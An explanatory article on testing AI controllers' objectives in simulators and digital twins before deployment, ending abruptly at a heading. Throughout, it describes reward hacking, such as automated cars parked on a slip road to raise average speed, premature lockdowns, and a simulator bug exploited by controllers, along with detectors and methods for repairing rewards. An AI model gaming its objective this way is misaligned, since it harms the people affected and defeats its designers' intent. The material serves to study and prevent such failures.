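# Testing AI objectives in digital twins and simulators before they control real complex systems

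## What it means to test an objective in a simulator

Testing an objective in a simulator means having an AI system manage a simulated road network, fishery, power grid or epidemic before it manages a real one, to find out whether pursuing the goal its designers wrote down produces the results they want. Engineers also simulate control systems to check whether they work. Testing the objective is meant to find a different fault, where the system works as designed but its goal is wrong.

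Suppose a city wants shorter journeys. It uses a controller that sets the acceleration of a few automated cars, and tells it to maximise the average speed of traffic on a stretch of motorway. The controller can raise that average by holding its own cars on the slip road. The cars already on the motorway, which greatly outnumber the held cars, then don't have to slow down to let anyone in, so average speed rises. But average journey time also rises, because the people in the held cars are stuck on the slip road. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, produced this behaviour in simulation by training a controller on average speed instead of commute time.

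A controller is the rule or trained AI policy that chooses actions in the system. "Policy" is the term used in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The written objective is the reward function or performance target the controller is built to maximise, such as average speed for a traffic controller. It is often called the proxy in the literature. The intended objective is what the people responsible want from the system, such as shorter journeys, whether or not they have written it down. A specification failure occurs when doing well on the written objective means doing badly on the intended one. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the written score but makes the intended outcome worse, such as holding cars on a slip road.

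Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, put the idea as an inequality. Let $r$ be the intended reward, $\hat r$ the written one, and $J_r(\pi)$ the total intended reward that a controller $\pi$ can expect to collect. The written reward is misspecified in a given environment if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r)$$

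where $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ is a best possible controller by the written reward and $\pi^*_r$ a best possible one by the intended reward. The inequality counts any shortfall, however small, so in practice somebody has to decide how large a shortfall matters. It also holds or fails relative to an environment. On a closed ring road with no slip roads, average speed and journey time move together, and the city's objective would do no harm. A verdict on an objective is therefore always a verdict on that objective in some particular system, or in some particular model of it.

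### Why not experiment on the real system

Roads, fisheries and epidemics are complex adaptive systems, meaning that their many parts interact and change what they do in response to each other and to whoever manages them. Much of what matters is emergent behaviour, which arises from these interactions and is not built into any single part. A traffic jam, for example, can form without any driver intending it. Small changes can have large effects, and the present state depends on history, so an experimenter cannot reset the system and try the other option. Some experiments are also unacceptable, such as letting an infection spread through one city to see how a lockdown rule compares in another.

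Minnesota once ran an experiment of this kind on ramp metering, which is closely related to the slip-road trick. Ramp meters are traffic signals on motorway entrances. According to Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014), they space out merging cars and keep the number of vehicles at a bottleneck just below its capacity. Drivers in Minneapolis and Saint Paul doubted that the waiting was worth it, and in 2000 the state legislature ordered a shutdown study. The state's transport department, MnDOT, put the study's cost at $651,600. According to the *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*, the plan was to take measurements for five weeks with the meters on, then switch off 430 meters for six weeks.

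With the meters off, drivers spent an average of 2.31 minutes less in each ramp queue, but motorway volume fell by 9 per cent and travel times became much harder to predict. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* concluded that the meters saved time overall when ramp and motorway time were added together. Crashes rose by 26 per cent during the shutdown, according to USDOT's *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002). Another analysis, *Ramp Meters on Trial*, found that on one of the two routes it examined, the meters helped trips of more than three exits and hurt shorter ones. Whether the meters worked therefore depended on which outcomes were measured and for which drivers. The state then changed its control strategy to limit waiting times. USDOT attributes a fall in the share of commuters who wanted a complete shutdown, from 21 per cent in 2000 to about 14 per cent in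 2001, to that change.

The shutdown successfully tested an objective and led to a revision, but it also exposed the public to more crashes and compared only two settings, on and off. A reinforcement-learning controller may go through millions of trial interactions before its behaviour settles, too many to run on a working motorway.

### Three kinds of simulator

A simulator is any computer model that takes a controller's actions and returns what the system would do next. An agent-based model does this by representing many individual actors, each with its own rules, whose interactions produce the system's behaviour. According to *A hybrid simulation model of HIV program interventions*, the actors in health care models are typically patients, households and providers, who respond to their surroundings and change them for everyone else. The traffic simulator in the slip-road case works similarly.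 Each simulated driver travels as fast as possible and tends to brake when too close to the car ahead, and these rules produce congestion at the merge.

A digital twin is a simulator of one particular real system, updated with data from it and used to inform decisions about it. The term emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA and has no common definition. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines it, for its own purposes, as a set of virtual constructs that "mimics the structure, context, and behavior of a natural, engineered, or social system", takes in data from its physical counterpart as that counterpart changes, can predict, and informs decisions of value. The committee adapted an aerospace definition, adding a sentence that explicitly requires two-way interaction. Data from the physical system update the model,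 and an automatic controller or a person uses the model's results to change the physical system. This exchange may happen in real time for a wind farm, or after each flight for an aircraft engine.

The two-way requirement excludes many models that people call digital twins. The pandemic simulator that Pan and colleagues used takes its population and infection dynamics from Austin, Texas, but a model fitted to a city's data is a twin in the committee's sense only if the two-way exchange with the city continues. The requirement also means that a twin is only partly in use during a test before deployment, because data flow in from the real system but the candidate controller's actions must stay inside the model until somebody approves the controller. Calling a model a digital twin doesn't guarantee its quality either. *The role of computational science in digital twins*, by Karen Willcox, who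 chaired the committee, and Brittany Segundo, its study director, summarises the committee's warning that the publicity around digital twins currently outweighs the evidence of success.

A learned simulator, or world model, is trained on recorded data instead of built from known laws. Nan Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, mentions diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, that stand in for physics, and language models that stand in for human users. Such models can simulate things that nobody could write equations for. But the records show how the system behaved under its previous management, and a new controller may push it into conditions they do not cover. The National Academies committee recommends a twin built around data only where data are abundant and the decisions stay largely within the conditions they represent. In other cases, it recommends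 a mathematical model at the core, fitted to the data. The categories overlap, since a digital twin of a city can contain an agent-based model of its drivers and a learned model of its weather.

### The test as a loop

With any of these simulators, the test has five steps.

1. Write the objective. At the same time, list the other things that would count as success or harm.
2. Optimise a controller against the written objective in the simulator. The optimisation has to be thorough, because a half-trained controller may never find the slip-road trick.
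3. Run the finished controller many times, from different starting conditions, and record what it does as well as what it scores.
4. Score those runs with measures that played no part in the training.
5. Revise the objective and go round again, or proceed.

The list in step one should separate rewards, metrics and constraints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reward as a training signal, a metric as a claim about performance, and a constraint as a requirement that must be met whatever the score. In the traffic case, the reward is average speed, journey time is a metric, and the absence of collisions is a constraint. Each must also correspond to something the simulator tracks. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating robots, focuses largely on this problem. If the traffic model creates cars only when they join the motorway, it has no record of how long they waited to join.

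Step four provides most of the evidence. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of it for a buyer who receives a controller as a sealed program and cannot see what the vendor trained it on. The buyer lists every performance indicator that matters, including those the vendor may have ignored, and first runs the controller without any simulated noise. A run fails if the controller misses its goal or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a fixed limit. Both conditions are needed because a controller can avoid every safety violation by ending the run immediately.

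They then put an upper bound on the controller's true failure rate. By their formula, 45 runs without a failure are enough to claim, with 90 per cent confidence, that the controller fails less than 5 per cent of the time. This bound applies only to runs in the simulator. Another ten thousand runs would tighten it but would not show how often the controller fails on a real road.

GS and colleagues reject a controller that fails under noise-free conditions for "specification deviation", but a badly trained controller would fail there too. An evaluator who knows the written objective can distinguish the two causes. A high score on that objective with poor results on other measures suggests a fault in the objective, while poor results on both suggest a fault in the training. Averages can also mislead at this stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a network controller whose average reward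 improves while its worst few per cent of outcomes deteriorate, and recommends watching recordings of the highest-scoring runs.

If evaluators can measure journey time, they should often train the controller on it directly, and many tests will end with that change. But some measures are unavailable where the controller has to learn or operate. Pan and colleagues point out that in traffic control or epidemic response, the true reward may be observable only occasionally, or never. Other measures are hard to write as a formula. A traffic engineer who sees a row of cars standing on a slip road knows that something is wrong before choosing a statistic to measure it.

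Research benchmarks avoid this difficulty because the experimenters write both the proxy objective and the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) both use the traffic simulator this way. In the 2026 paper, the true reward is a formula that favours low commute times and gentle acceleration. A city's evaluators have no such formula to check against, so they can find only the harms they thought to measure or happen to notice.

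Step five is usually informal. A designer looks at the behaviour, edits the reward by hand and retrains. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this process is slow, ad hoc and dependent on a knowledge of reinforcement learning that many domain experts lack. Their alternative collects judgements on pairs of runs, typically one from the newly trained controller and one from an existing reference controller, and uses them to learn a correction to the written reward. In their experiments, a statistical model supplied the judgements in place of people. With either method, each revision makes the test less independent of the training. Once the written objective includes ramp waiting time, for example, the controller is trained to score well on it, so the evaluators need something else to check.

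### Four possible outcomes

The loop's results depend on whether the written objective is sound and whether the simulator is adequate, meaning close enough to the real system in the respects that matter for this objective. Evaluators know neither in advance. Establishing that the simulator is adequate takes both verification, which checks that the code correctly computes the intended model, and validation, which checks that the model represents the real system well enough for a stated use.

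| | Simulator adequate | Simulator inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Objective flawed | True alarm: average speed rises, journey times get worse, and the same would happen on the road | Missed failure: the results look clean because the simulator leaves out whatever suffers, such as the queue on the slip road |
| Objective sound | Justified pass: the independent measures hold up, as they would on the road | False alarm: bad behaviour appears, but a fault in the simulator causes it, such as simulated drivers who never make room for a merging car |

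An observer sees only an alarm or a clean result and cannot tell which column it belongs to. The right-hand column also shows only the typical errors. A poor simulator can give the correct result by luck. It can also overstate a controller's performance on every measure at once. This is one form of simulator exploitation, in which a controller scores well because the simulator is wrong in its favour. Even with a sound objective, the controller then gets a clean result but performs worse in the real system than in the simulator. This difference in performance is the sim-to-real gap.

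GS and colleagues draw nearly the same two axes, calling the second "environment deviation", and test it by adding noise to the controller's observations and actions. This exposes a controller that depends on perfect sensors, but it would not expose a slip road missing from the simulator, because noise doesn't add what the model lacks. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) traces one such gap, in agents built on large pre-trained models, to simulated environments that omit the real burdens of operation, such as delay. If delay carries no penalty in the simulator, an agent that wastes time can still score well.

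Alarms are easier to check than clean results because an alarm comes with a recorded behaviour. An engineer can check, for example, whether holding cars on a slip road would really speed up traffic on the motorway, as the Minnesota figures suggest it can. A clean result has no such behaviour to examine, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to examine the simulator instead.

### How faithful the simulator has to be

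Jiang distinguishes two roles for simulators that people in reinforcement learning tend to confuse. He noticed the difference when he suggested building a simulator for a wireless network project and his collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator had in mind a near-exact replica, in which designers train a controller without the limits of the real system and then deploy it. Jiang meant a much cruder model that takes little effort to build but captures the essential dynamics. The team uses it to rehearse the whole design process, from data collection to final evaluation, under the same limits they will face in reality. They keep the process but not the controller it produces. Jiang writes that success in the crude model doesn't guarantee success in the real system, but the model can rule out options that had no chance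 of working.

Jiang distinguishes a "digital twin" from a "vibe simulator", but he uses the first term differently from the National Academies. He defines a digital twin by its fidelity and does not require it to receive live data. The National Academies committee requires a twin to exchange data with its counterpart, but allows it to be a simplified model if that is fit for the decision at hand.

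An objective test fits neither of Jiang's roles exactly. It examines what the trained controller does, so evaluators cannot disregard the controller as they would in a rehearsal, yet the designers may still retrain it on real data before it goes live. A rough simulator is often enough to reject an objective. Reproducing the slip-road failure, for example, requires little more than a merge, a rule for following the car ahead and a clock for each vehicle. Passing an objective requires something close to the faithful replica, at least in every part of the system where the written and intended objectives could differ. Willcox and Segundo note that an exact copy is not always necessary or even desirable. A city testing an average-speed objective can leave out the physics of tyres, but it has to include the slip roads, the side streets, and the drivers who leave the motorway for those streets.

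## How a simulated run reveals a wrong objective

The slip-road trick comes from experiments in which Pan and colleagues wrote wrong objectives on purpose. They wrote an intended objective for each of four simulated environments, then nine proxies that departed from those objectives in known ways. They trained controllers on the proxies and scored the controllers on the intended objectives. Other researchers had reported many cases of reward hacking, often in games and small grid worlds. By planting the errors, Pan and colleagues could see how often a wrong objective does damage and when the damage shows up in a simulated run.

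### Nine planted errors

In the traffic environment, automated cars share the road with simulated human drivers, either at a motorway merge or at a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. In the COVID environment, the controller sets the level of social distancing for a simulated population. In the glucose environment, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

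The errors are of three types. A misweighting includes the right quantities but weights them wrongly, such as a traffic reward that counts both commute time and acceleration (a stand-in for carbon emissions) but gives acceleration too little weight. An ontological error uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of commute time. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

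| Environment | Intended objective | Fault in the written objective | Type | Intended score fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
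| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Same | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | High score, smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari | Same | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
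| Glucose | Low expected cost to the patient | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine errors lowered the intended score, so a wrong objective is often harmful but not always. In one of the Atari cases, the controller earned its reward by staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the intended objective was the game's own score. Larger neural networks did shoot less, but they also flew better, survived much longer and collected points for the checkpoints they passed. (Some controllers instead found a bug in the simulator that stopped the plane from moving, which is a fault in the simulator and not only in the objective.)

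The "no" entries also depend on how strongly the researchers optimized the objective. The table mostly shows the effect of making the networks larger. When they trained an Atari controller for longer on the objective that undervalues smooth movement, the written and intended scores moved together at first, and then the intended score fell.

In the glucose case, whether the objective is wrong depends on whose intentions count. The written objective was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues based the intended objective on a patient with little money, who wants the lowest expected bill for insulin and hospital visits. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks reduced the risk further, but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall. Many doctors would call that a success. In later work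 on repairing rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues swapped the two objectives, making cost the proxy and health risk the intended objective, and the controller then saved money but worsened the patient's health. Simulation alone can't establish which of these results is the failure, so evaluators have to decide whose wishes they are testing against before they score anything.

### Merging cars and early lockdowns

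At the merge, the controller receives the position and speed of each automated car and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it. It sets how hard each automated car accelerates or brakes. Neither these observations nor the average-speed reward includes how long anyone has been travelling.

Smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slows the cars already on the motorway. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars before the merge, which can raise the score because the written objective is average speed. In an invented example with 20 cars, two of them automated, the average is 20 metres per second if both automated cars merge and everyone slows to that speed. If both stop on the slip road, they never arrive, but the other 18 cars drive at 25 metres per second. The average, including the two stopped cars, is then 22.5 metres per second, an eighth higher.

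The COVID failure is harder to see. Each simulated day, the infection spreads and the controller receives test results, though never the true number of infections. It then raises, lowers or keeps the current stage of restrictions, of which there are five. The written objective covers health and the economy, and the intended one adds a political cost. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, give the formulas for the version of this environment that they use. The intended reward on day $t$ is

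$$r_t = -10\,C_t - 10\,P_t - 0.1\left(\frac{s_t}{4}\right)^{1.5} - 0.02\,|s_t - s_{t-1}|$$

where $C_t$ is the share of the population in critical condition and $s_t$ is the stage of restrictions, from 0 to 4. The last term discourages frequent changes. $P_t$ is the political cost. It applies only when the controller tightens restrictions by a stage while fewer than 0.5 per cent of people are infected, critically ill or dead, and in that case

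$$P_t = \left(\frac{0.005 - \rho_{t-1}}{0.005}\right)^2$$

where $\rho_{t-1}$ is that share on the previous day. The written objective is the same formula without $P_t$.

The intended objective deducts 10 points for tightening restrictions when nobody is infected, the same penalty as for 100 days at the strictest stage. The written objective deducts only 0.02 points for that decision, plus the small daily penalty for the new stage, so it barely discourages early action. The larger networks in Pan and colleagues' experiments tightened restrictions much sooner than the smaller ones. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger networks did well on health and the economy. They did badly only on the political term, because they imposed strict rules when the public could see little sign of an epidemic.

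Some public health officials would prefer the larger network's policy despite its political drawbacks. The simulated run is useful to them too, because it lets them decide whether to tighten restrictions before hospitals fill up, which nobody had discussed when writing the objective.

### Sudden shifts as controllers become more capable

To see when these failures appear, Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the written score tended to rise and the intended score to fall. In four of the nine cases, the intended score fell suddenly. For example, the controller parked its cars instead of merging when its network was above a certain size. The researchers call these thresholds phase transitions. An evaluator who extrapolated from the intended scores of the smaller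 networks would have predicted acceptable behaviour from the larger ones.

Larger networks do not always perform better, so the researchers also tried other ways to make the controller more capable. In the traffic environment, they rounded the controller's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the written score roughly the same and lowered the intended one. In the COVID environment, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the controller more accurate information about the epidemic. The written score again changed little, and the intended score fell slightly.

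Checking in advance that the written and intended scores correlate does not rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues computed this correlation over 30 runs and found that it was positive in most of the cases they examined, including cases with reward hacking. It was negative only for the objective that replaced commute time with speed at the merge. The correlation was also lower for trained controllers than for controllers at the start of training. It describes only the runs that a controller produces now, and training then pushes the controller towards the runs with the highest written scores, where the two scores may no longer agree.

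These results imply two conditions for detecting a wrong objective. Testers have to score the run on a measure outside the written objective, because the failing controllers scored as well as the others or better on the written one. The tested controller also has to be at least as capable as the one that will go live, and capability depends on more than the size of its neural network. If a city tests a controller that adjusts speeds once a second and then installs one that adjusts them ten times a second, the tested controller may have been below the threshold at which the failure appears. The same is true if the city later adds better sensors or lets the controller keep learning on the road, so each of these changes is a reason to repeat the test.

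Nobody can look up the threshold for a new system. Some of the networks in these experiments were tiny, and the sizes at which they changed behaviour apply only to those environments. Evaluators can get some margin by also testing controllers larger than the one they plan to use. If they train a range of sizes and two neighbouring sizes manage the same road in visibly different ways, the difference is worth investigating even when no measure on the list has changed.

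### When nobody has written the intended objective

Pan and colleagues could see every failure because they had written the intended objectives themselves, an advantage that a real transport department lacks.

One response is to score the run on many measures and hope that at least one covers whatever the written objective left out. This works well for the merging cars, since commute time is an obvious thing to check, but less well for the lockdowns, where an evaluator could add measures of deaths, hospital admissions and days under restrictions and still find nothing wrong. The team that wrote the reward is likely to leave the same things off the list of measures, so it would help to have other people write the list, such as bus operators or the ambulance service in the traffic case. Evaluators can count behaviours as well as outcomes, such as how many cars are stationary or how often restrictions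 tighten while infections are low. The simulator already holds the data, so these counts take little extra work.

Experts can also look at the runs directly, which is enough to catch the parked cars. To catch the lockdown failure, they have to notice that restrictions are strict while hospitals are quiet, and also judge that this is a problem. An epidemiologist might consider it good planning, even if a mayor would expect it to cause a riot. Neither Pan and colleagues nor the later work on reward repair tested whether human experts catch such failures. In the original experiments, one author labelled the controllers as acceptable or problematic based on their scores on the intended objective.

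A third response, which requires no measure of harm, is to compare the new controller's behaviour with that of a controller people already trust. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this, called Polynomaly, from 74 traffic and COVID controllers, 38 of which they considered problematic. For each type of error, they chose a small or medium-sized network as the trusted controller.

1. Run the new controller in the simulator.
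2. At regular intervals, take the situation it has reached and work out how likely each controller would be to choose each possible action there.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, using one of two standard formulas, the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance.
4. Combine the distances from the whole run into one suspicion score, using either their mean or their range.

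The results below are the probability, in per cent, that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic controller a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Environment and error | Controllers (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
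| Merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merge, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| COVID, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector falls below 60 per cent on at least one row. The two detectors that use the mean do little better than guessing on the parked cars, and one of them does worse than guessing on the lockdowns. The range does much better on the lockdowns, possibly because the problematic controllers differ from the trusted one mainly on the few days when they tighten early, and a mean over 200 steps hides those days. But an evaluator would need labelled examples to choose a detector, and the method was supposed to work without them. The benchmark is also easier than a real test in one respect, since it leaves out every controller the labeller found ambiguous.

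These detectors are limited because they measure how much a controller's behavior differs from the trusted controller's, rather than how much harm it does. The trusted controller performs acceptably but not as well as possible, so a controller that improves on it must also behave differently. Somebody still has to judge whether a difference is an improvement.

### Repairing the objective from comparisons

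The reward-repair method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in 2025 adds that judgement. They call it Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. It keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction:

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is the state of the system, $a$ the action, $s'$ the state that follows, and $g_t$ a neural network that starts at zero. After each round of comparisons between the new controller and the reference controller, the method refits the correction so that preferred runs tend to score higher. The fit assumes that a person prefers run $\tau_1$ to run $\tau_2$ with probability

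$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(\tau_1)-\hat r(\tau_2))}}$$

so the choice is nearly certain when the scores are far apart and close to a coin toss when they are equal.

A judge's preferences alone don't determine how to correct the reward. If a judge prefers an ordinary merge to a parked car, the correction could add points for everything the merging driver did or take points away from parking. The method therefore favours taking points away, and it discourages any correction on pairs that the original reward already ranked properly. Without these two restrictions, the corrected reward began to overvalue the reference controller's mediocre actions.

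Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the traffic, COVID and glucose environments and on a toy grid world where a robot should water tomatoes. They compared it with several alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone. After two rounds of repair, PBRR performed substantially better on the intended objective than every alternative in three of the four environments, and in traffic it matched the method that learned from scratch. When they repeated the comparison with nine random seeds, PBRR had a statistically significant lead over every alternative in at least one round in every environment except traffic. It ended up better than the reference controller in all four environments.

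The reference controller didn't have to perform well, since a randomly initialised network was about as useful a reference as one that imitated human drivers or past government policy. In this method the reference mainly provides contrast, by reaching situations that the new controller avoids, and the values come from the judge. This fits the mixed results of the Polynomaly detectors, which had this contrast but no judge.

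The tomato world also shows why each revised objective needs a new run. After 1,800 preferences, the method that learned from scratch rewarded every entry into a square with a tomato, because judges favoured runs that visited more tomatoes. The intended reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, when the robot waters it. The resulting robot stayed at a single tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. The preferences were correct, but the objective learned from them was wrong, and the error appeared only once a controller optimised it.

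PBRR has several limits as a test of objectives. The researchers simulated preferences from the intended reward, with some random noise, because they judged expert labels too expensive. They collected 361 preferences per round for traffic, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for COVID. At one minute per comparison, a single COVID round would take an expert about 104 hours, although the 6,241 pairs come from 158 runs, which an expert might be able to rank instead. In the tomato world, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise parameter, a change that would, for example, lower a judge's accuracy on a given pair from 90 to 75 per cent. PBRR also needs a written reward that contains some information. Starting from a random reward, it didn't reach near-optimal performance in the tomato world.

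The method can also stop too early. If the repaired reward produces a controller that both the reward and the judge rank above the reference, the method makes no further changes, even if a much better option exists that neither controller has tried. The researchers prove that, under strong assumptions including noiseless judgements, a controller that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference. That guarantee is useful for a safety test, but its value depends on the quality of the reference.

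In the glucose environment, a repaired reward that had worked well led to worse and worse treatment when the researchers trained a new controller on it for much longer than they had during the repair. They advise training for about as long as they did during the repair. The capability condition therefore applies to repaired objectives too, and a hospital that later trains a stronger controller on the same reward would have to repeat the comparisons.

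### What can be caught without a simulator

To repair a wrong objective, someone has to judge runs from a simulator or a real system. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that needs neither because it specifies a reward from preferences between imagined outcomes.

The method begins with a conversation between two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They use a description of the task and of what the controller can observe to choose a small set of measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition or the severity of restrictions. They write each feature as a short program and guess the lowest and highest total it could reach over a run. The method then draws random totals from these ranges. One draw might combine few critical cases with months of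 strict lockdown, while another might combine many critical cases with looser rules. A labeller chooses between two draws that differ in at most two features, and the method uses the answers to fit a weight to each feature. To make each answer as informative as possible, it picks the pairs that the rewards still under consideration rank most differently.

The researchers took 500 real runs from each simulator, ranked them by the learned reward and by the intended one, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. In the first set of tests, the researchers labelled the pairs with a formula derived from the intended reward. With 2,000 noisy preferences, EARS scored 0.73 on the COVID objective that includes political cost and 0.94 on the one that omits it. It scored 0.74 on the glucose objective for health risk and 0.71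 on the one for cost. These scores may be too high, because the researchers fitted the labelling formula to the same 500 runs that they later used for scoring.

The second set of tests is closer to real use, because a language model labelled the pairs after reading a description of the goals that a careful official could write. For the glucose objective based on health risk, EARS scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description scored 0.27. In the COVID and traffic environments, EARS recovered the simple objective, which resembles a proxy, much better than the full one. For COVID, it scored 0.71 on the objective without political cost but 0.32 on the one that includes it, even with a very detailed description written by a model that had seen the true formula. For traffic, it scored 0.97 on average speed alone but 0.20, with an equally large standard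 error, on the objective that balances speed, safe distances and gentle acceleration. The labels probably explain much of the poor COVID result, since EARS did far better when the preferences came from the intended reward.

A method like this can still catch some errors early. Before anyone has built a model of the epidemic, officials can say whether they would tighten restrictions while infections are low, and their answer would show that the objective omits political cost. Questions about trade-offs can also correct bad weights. But they are unlikely to expose the slip-road trick, because it depends on how traffic responds when a few cars stop. An imagined run contains only totals, without any simulated traffic, and some combinations of totals may be physically impossible.

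The 500 runs used in the evaluation came from controllers at various stages of training on the intended reward, so they probably contain few of the strange behaviours that a wrong reward produces. A learned reward could rank these runs almost perfectly and still give its highest score to a row of parked cars. The researchers did not test this by training controllers on the learned rewards, because training takes a lot of computation in these environments. No people labelled the imagined runs either, so it is still unclear whether stakeholders can reason about them. For now, EARS looks like a way to write a better first draft of an objective, which must still be tested in a simulated run.

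### Scoring each rule under rival objectives

Water managers faced the problem of unwritten objectives long before reinforcement learning became popular. In the 1960s, the Harvard Water Program proposed that planners identify their objectives, turn them into design criteria, design a plan, and then work out how much they would regret having used one objective instead of another. In 2017, *Rival framings*, by Quinn, Reed and colleagues, applied a modern version of this method to the Red River in Vietnam.

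They start from the position that nobody knows the correct formula. Analysts write several plausible ones, optimise operating rules under each, and then score every rule under all the others. In the notation used earlier, let $\pi^*_j$ be the best rule under formulation $j$ and $J_i$ the score under formulation $i$. In the simplest case, where each formulation produces a single score, the regret is

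$$R_{ij} = J_i(\pi^*_i) - J_i(\pi^*_j)$$

The regret is what somebody who holds view $i$ loses when the operators adopt the rule that is best under view $j$. If the regrets are small, the choice of formula hardly matters, but if one is large, the stakeholders have to choose deliberately. A city that was unsure whether congestion means low speeds or long commutes could have trained one controller on each measure. The commute times under the speed-trained controller would have revealed the slip-road trick.

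The Red River case has four large reservoirs, which together hold about 22.7 billion cubic metres of water and can generate about 4,800 megawatts. Their operators have to produce hydropower, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi from floods. These goals conflict during the monsoon because flood protection requires low reservoirs with room for a sudden inflow, while power generation and irrigation benefit from full ones. The designers of Hoa Binh, the second-largest reservoir, meant it to lower the highest flood peak ever observed at Hanoi from 14.8 metres to 13.3, only 0.1 metres below the top of the 13.4-metre dikes.

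Quinn and colleagues wrote four formulations of the problem, which differ in their objectives and constraints and in how they turn each objective into a number. Some use the expected value, which treats risk neutrally, and others use the worst case (a min-max objective). For each formulation, an evolutionary algorithm searched for rules that set daily releases from the reservoirs. The 51-year historical record has too few extreme years to test a rule properly, so the researchers ran the rules on artificial river flows with the same statistical patterns. Because each formulation has several objectives, the search returned a set of rules with different trade-offs, and the researchers scored these sets under the competing formulations.

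The cross-scoring exposed a serious fault in the sensible-sounding objective of minimising expected flood damage. Rules optimised for it increased the risk of catastrophic floods in favour of hydropower. This can happen because expected damage is an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rule causes 10 units of damage every year, and another causes none in 99 years out of 100 and 900 in the remaining year. The second rule has an expected damage of 9, so an optimiser prefers it, although it floods the city once a century. The fault appears only under a formulation that scores extreme floods separately.

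Quinn and colleagues found that min-max objectives, which optimise for the worst case and are common in robust optimisation, also represented the trade-offs poorly because they were unstable. A worst case depends on a single simulated event, so a different sample of artificial years can change which rule looks best. An evaluator who adds a worst-case score to the independent measures should therefore check that it stays roughly the same when the simulation is rerun with new random inputs.

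Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Implications of Preference and Problem Formulation on the Operating Policies*, tested another set of optimised reservoir rules on random inputs not used in the optimisation. Whether the rules held up depended at least as much on how the researchers had formulated the objectives as on how well they had optimised the rules. They recommend that analysts try several formulations and plot the results of each to avoid missing an important trade-off.

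Comparing rival formulations avoids the need for one true formula, but it can't reveal a harm that every formulation leaves out. If none of the four includes a village just below a dam, flooding the village produces no regret in the comparison. The method still reduces this risk, because people with different interests can each write a formulation, and a concern has to appear in only one of them to show up in the scores. All the scores also come from the same simulator, because Quinn and colleagues kept the river model and the climate fixed so that any difference between the rules would come from the objectives. Fisheries scientists usually vary the model instead, testing one management rule on many models of the same fish stock.

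## Testing a management rule against many models: the practice in fisheries

Fisheries scientists call this practice management strategy evaluation, or MSE. They write down the whole procedure for setting the catch, run it on fish stocks simulated over decades, and compare it with other candidates before managers adopt one. According to *Management strategy evaluation*, a best-practice guide by Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, South Africa's anchovy fishery was the first to choose its rules this way, and the International Whaling Commission (IWC) has used the method since the late 1980s. A harvest rule is a controller that usually acts by setting a quota, and most are short formulas, not trained networks.

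Scientists cannot count all the fish in an ocean, so they estimate the size of a stock from records of catches and surveys. The same record may fit a large stock that grows slowly about as well as a small stock that grows fast, but the two would have different safe quotas. Scientists therefore build many models that fit the record and look for a management rule that does acceptably well in all of them.

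### One simulated year

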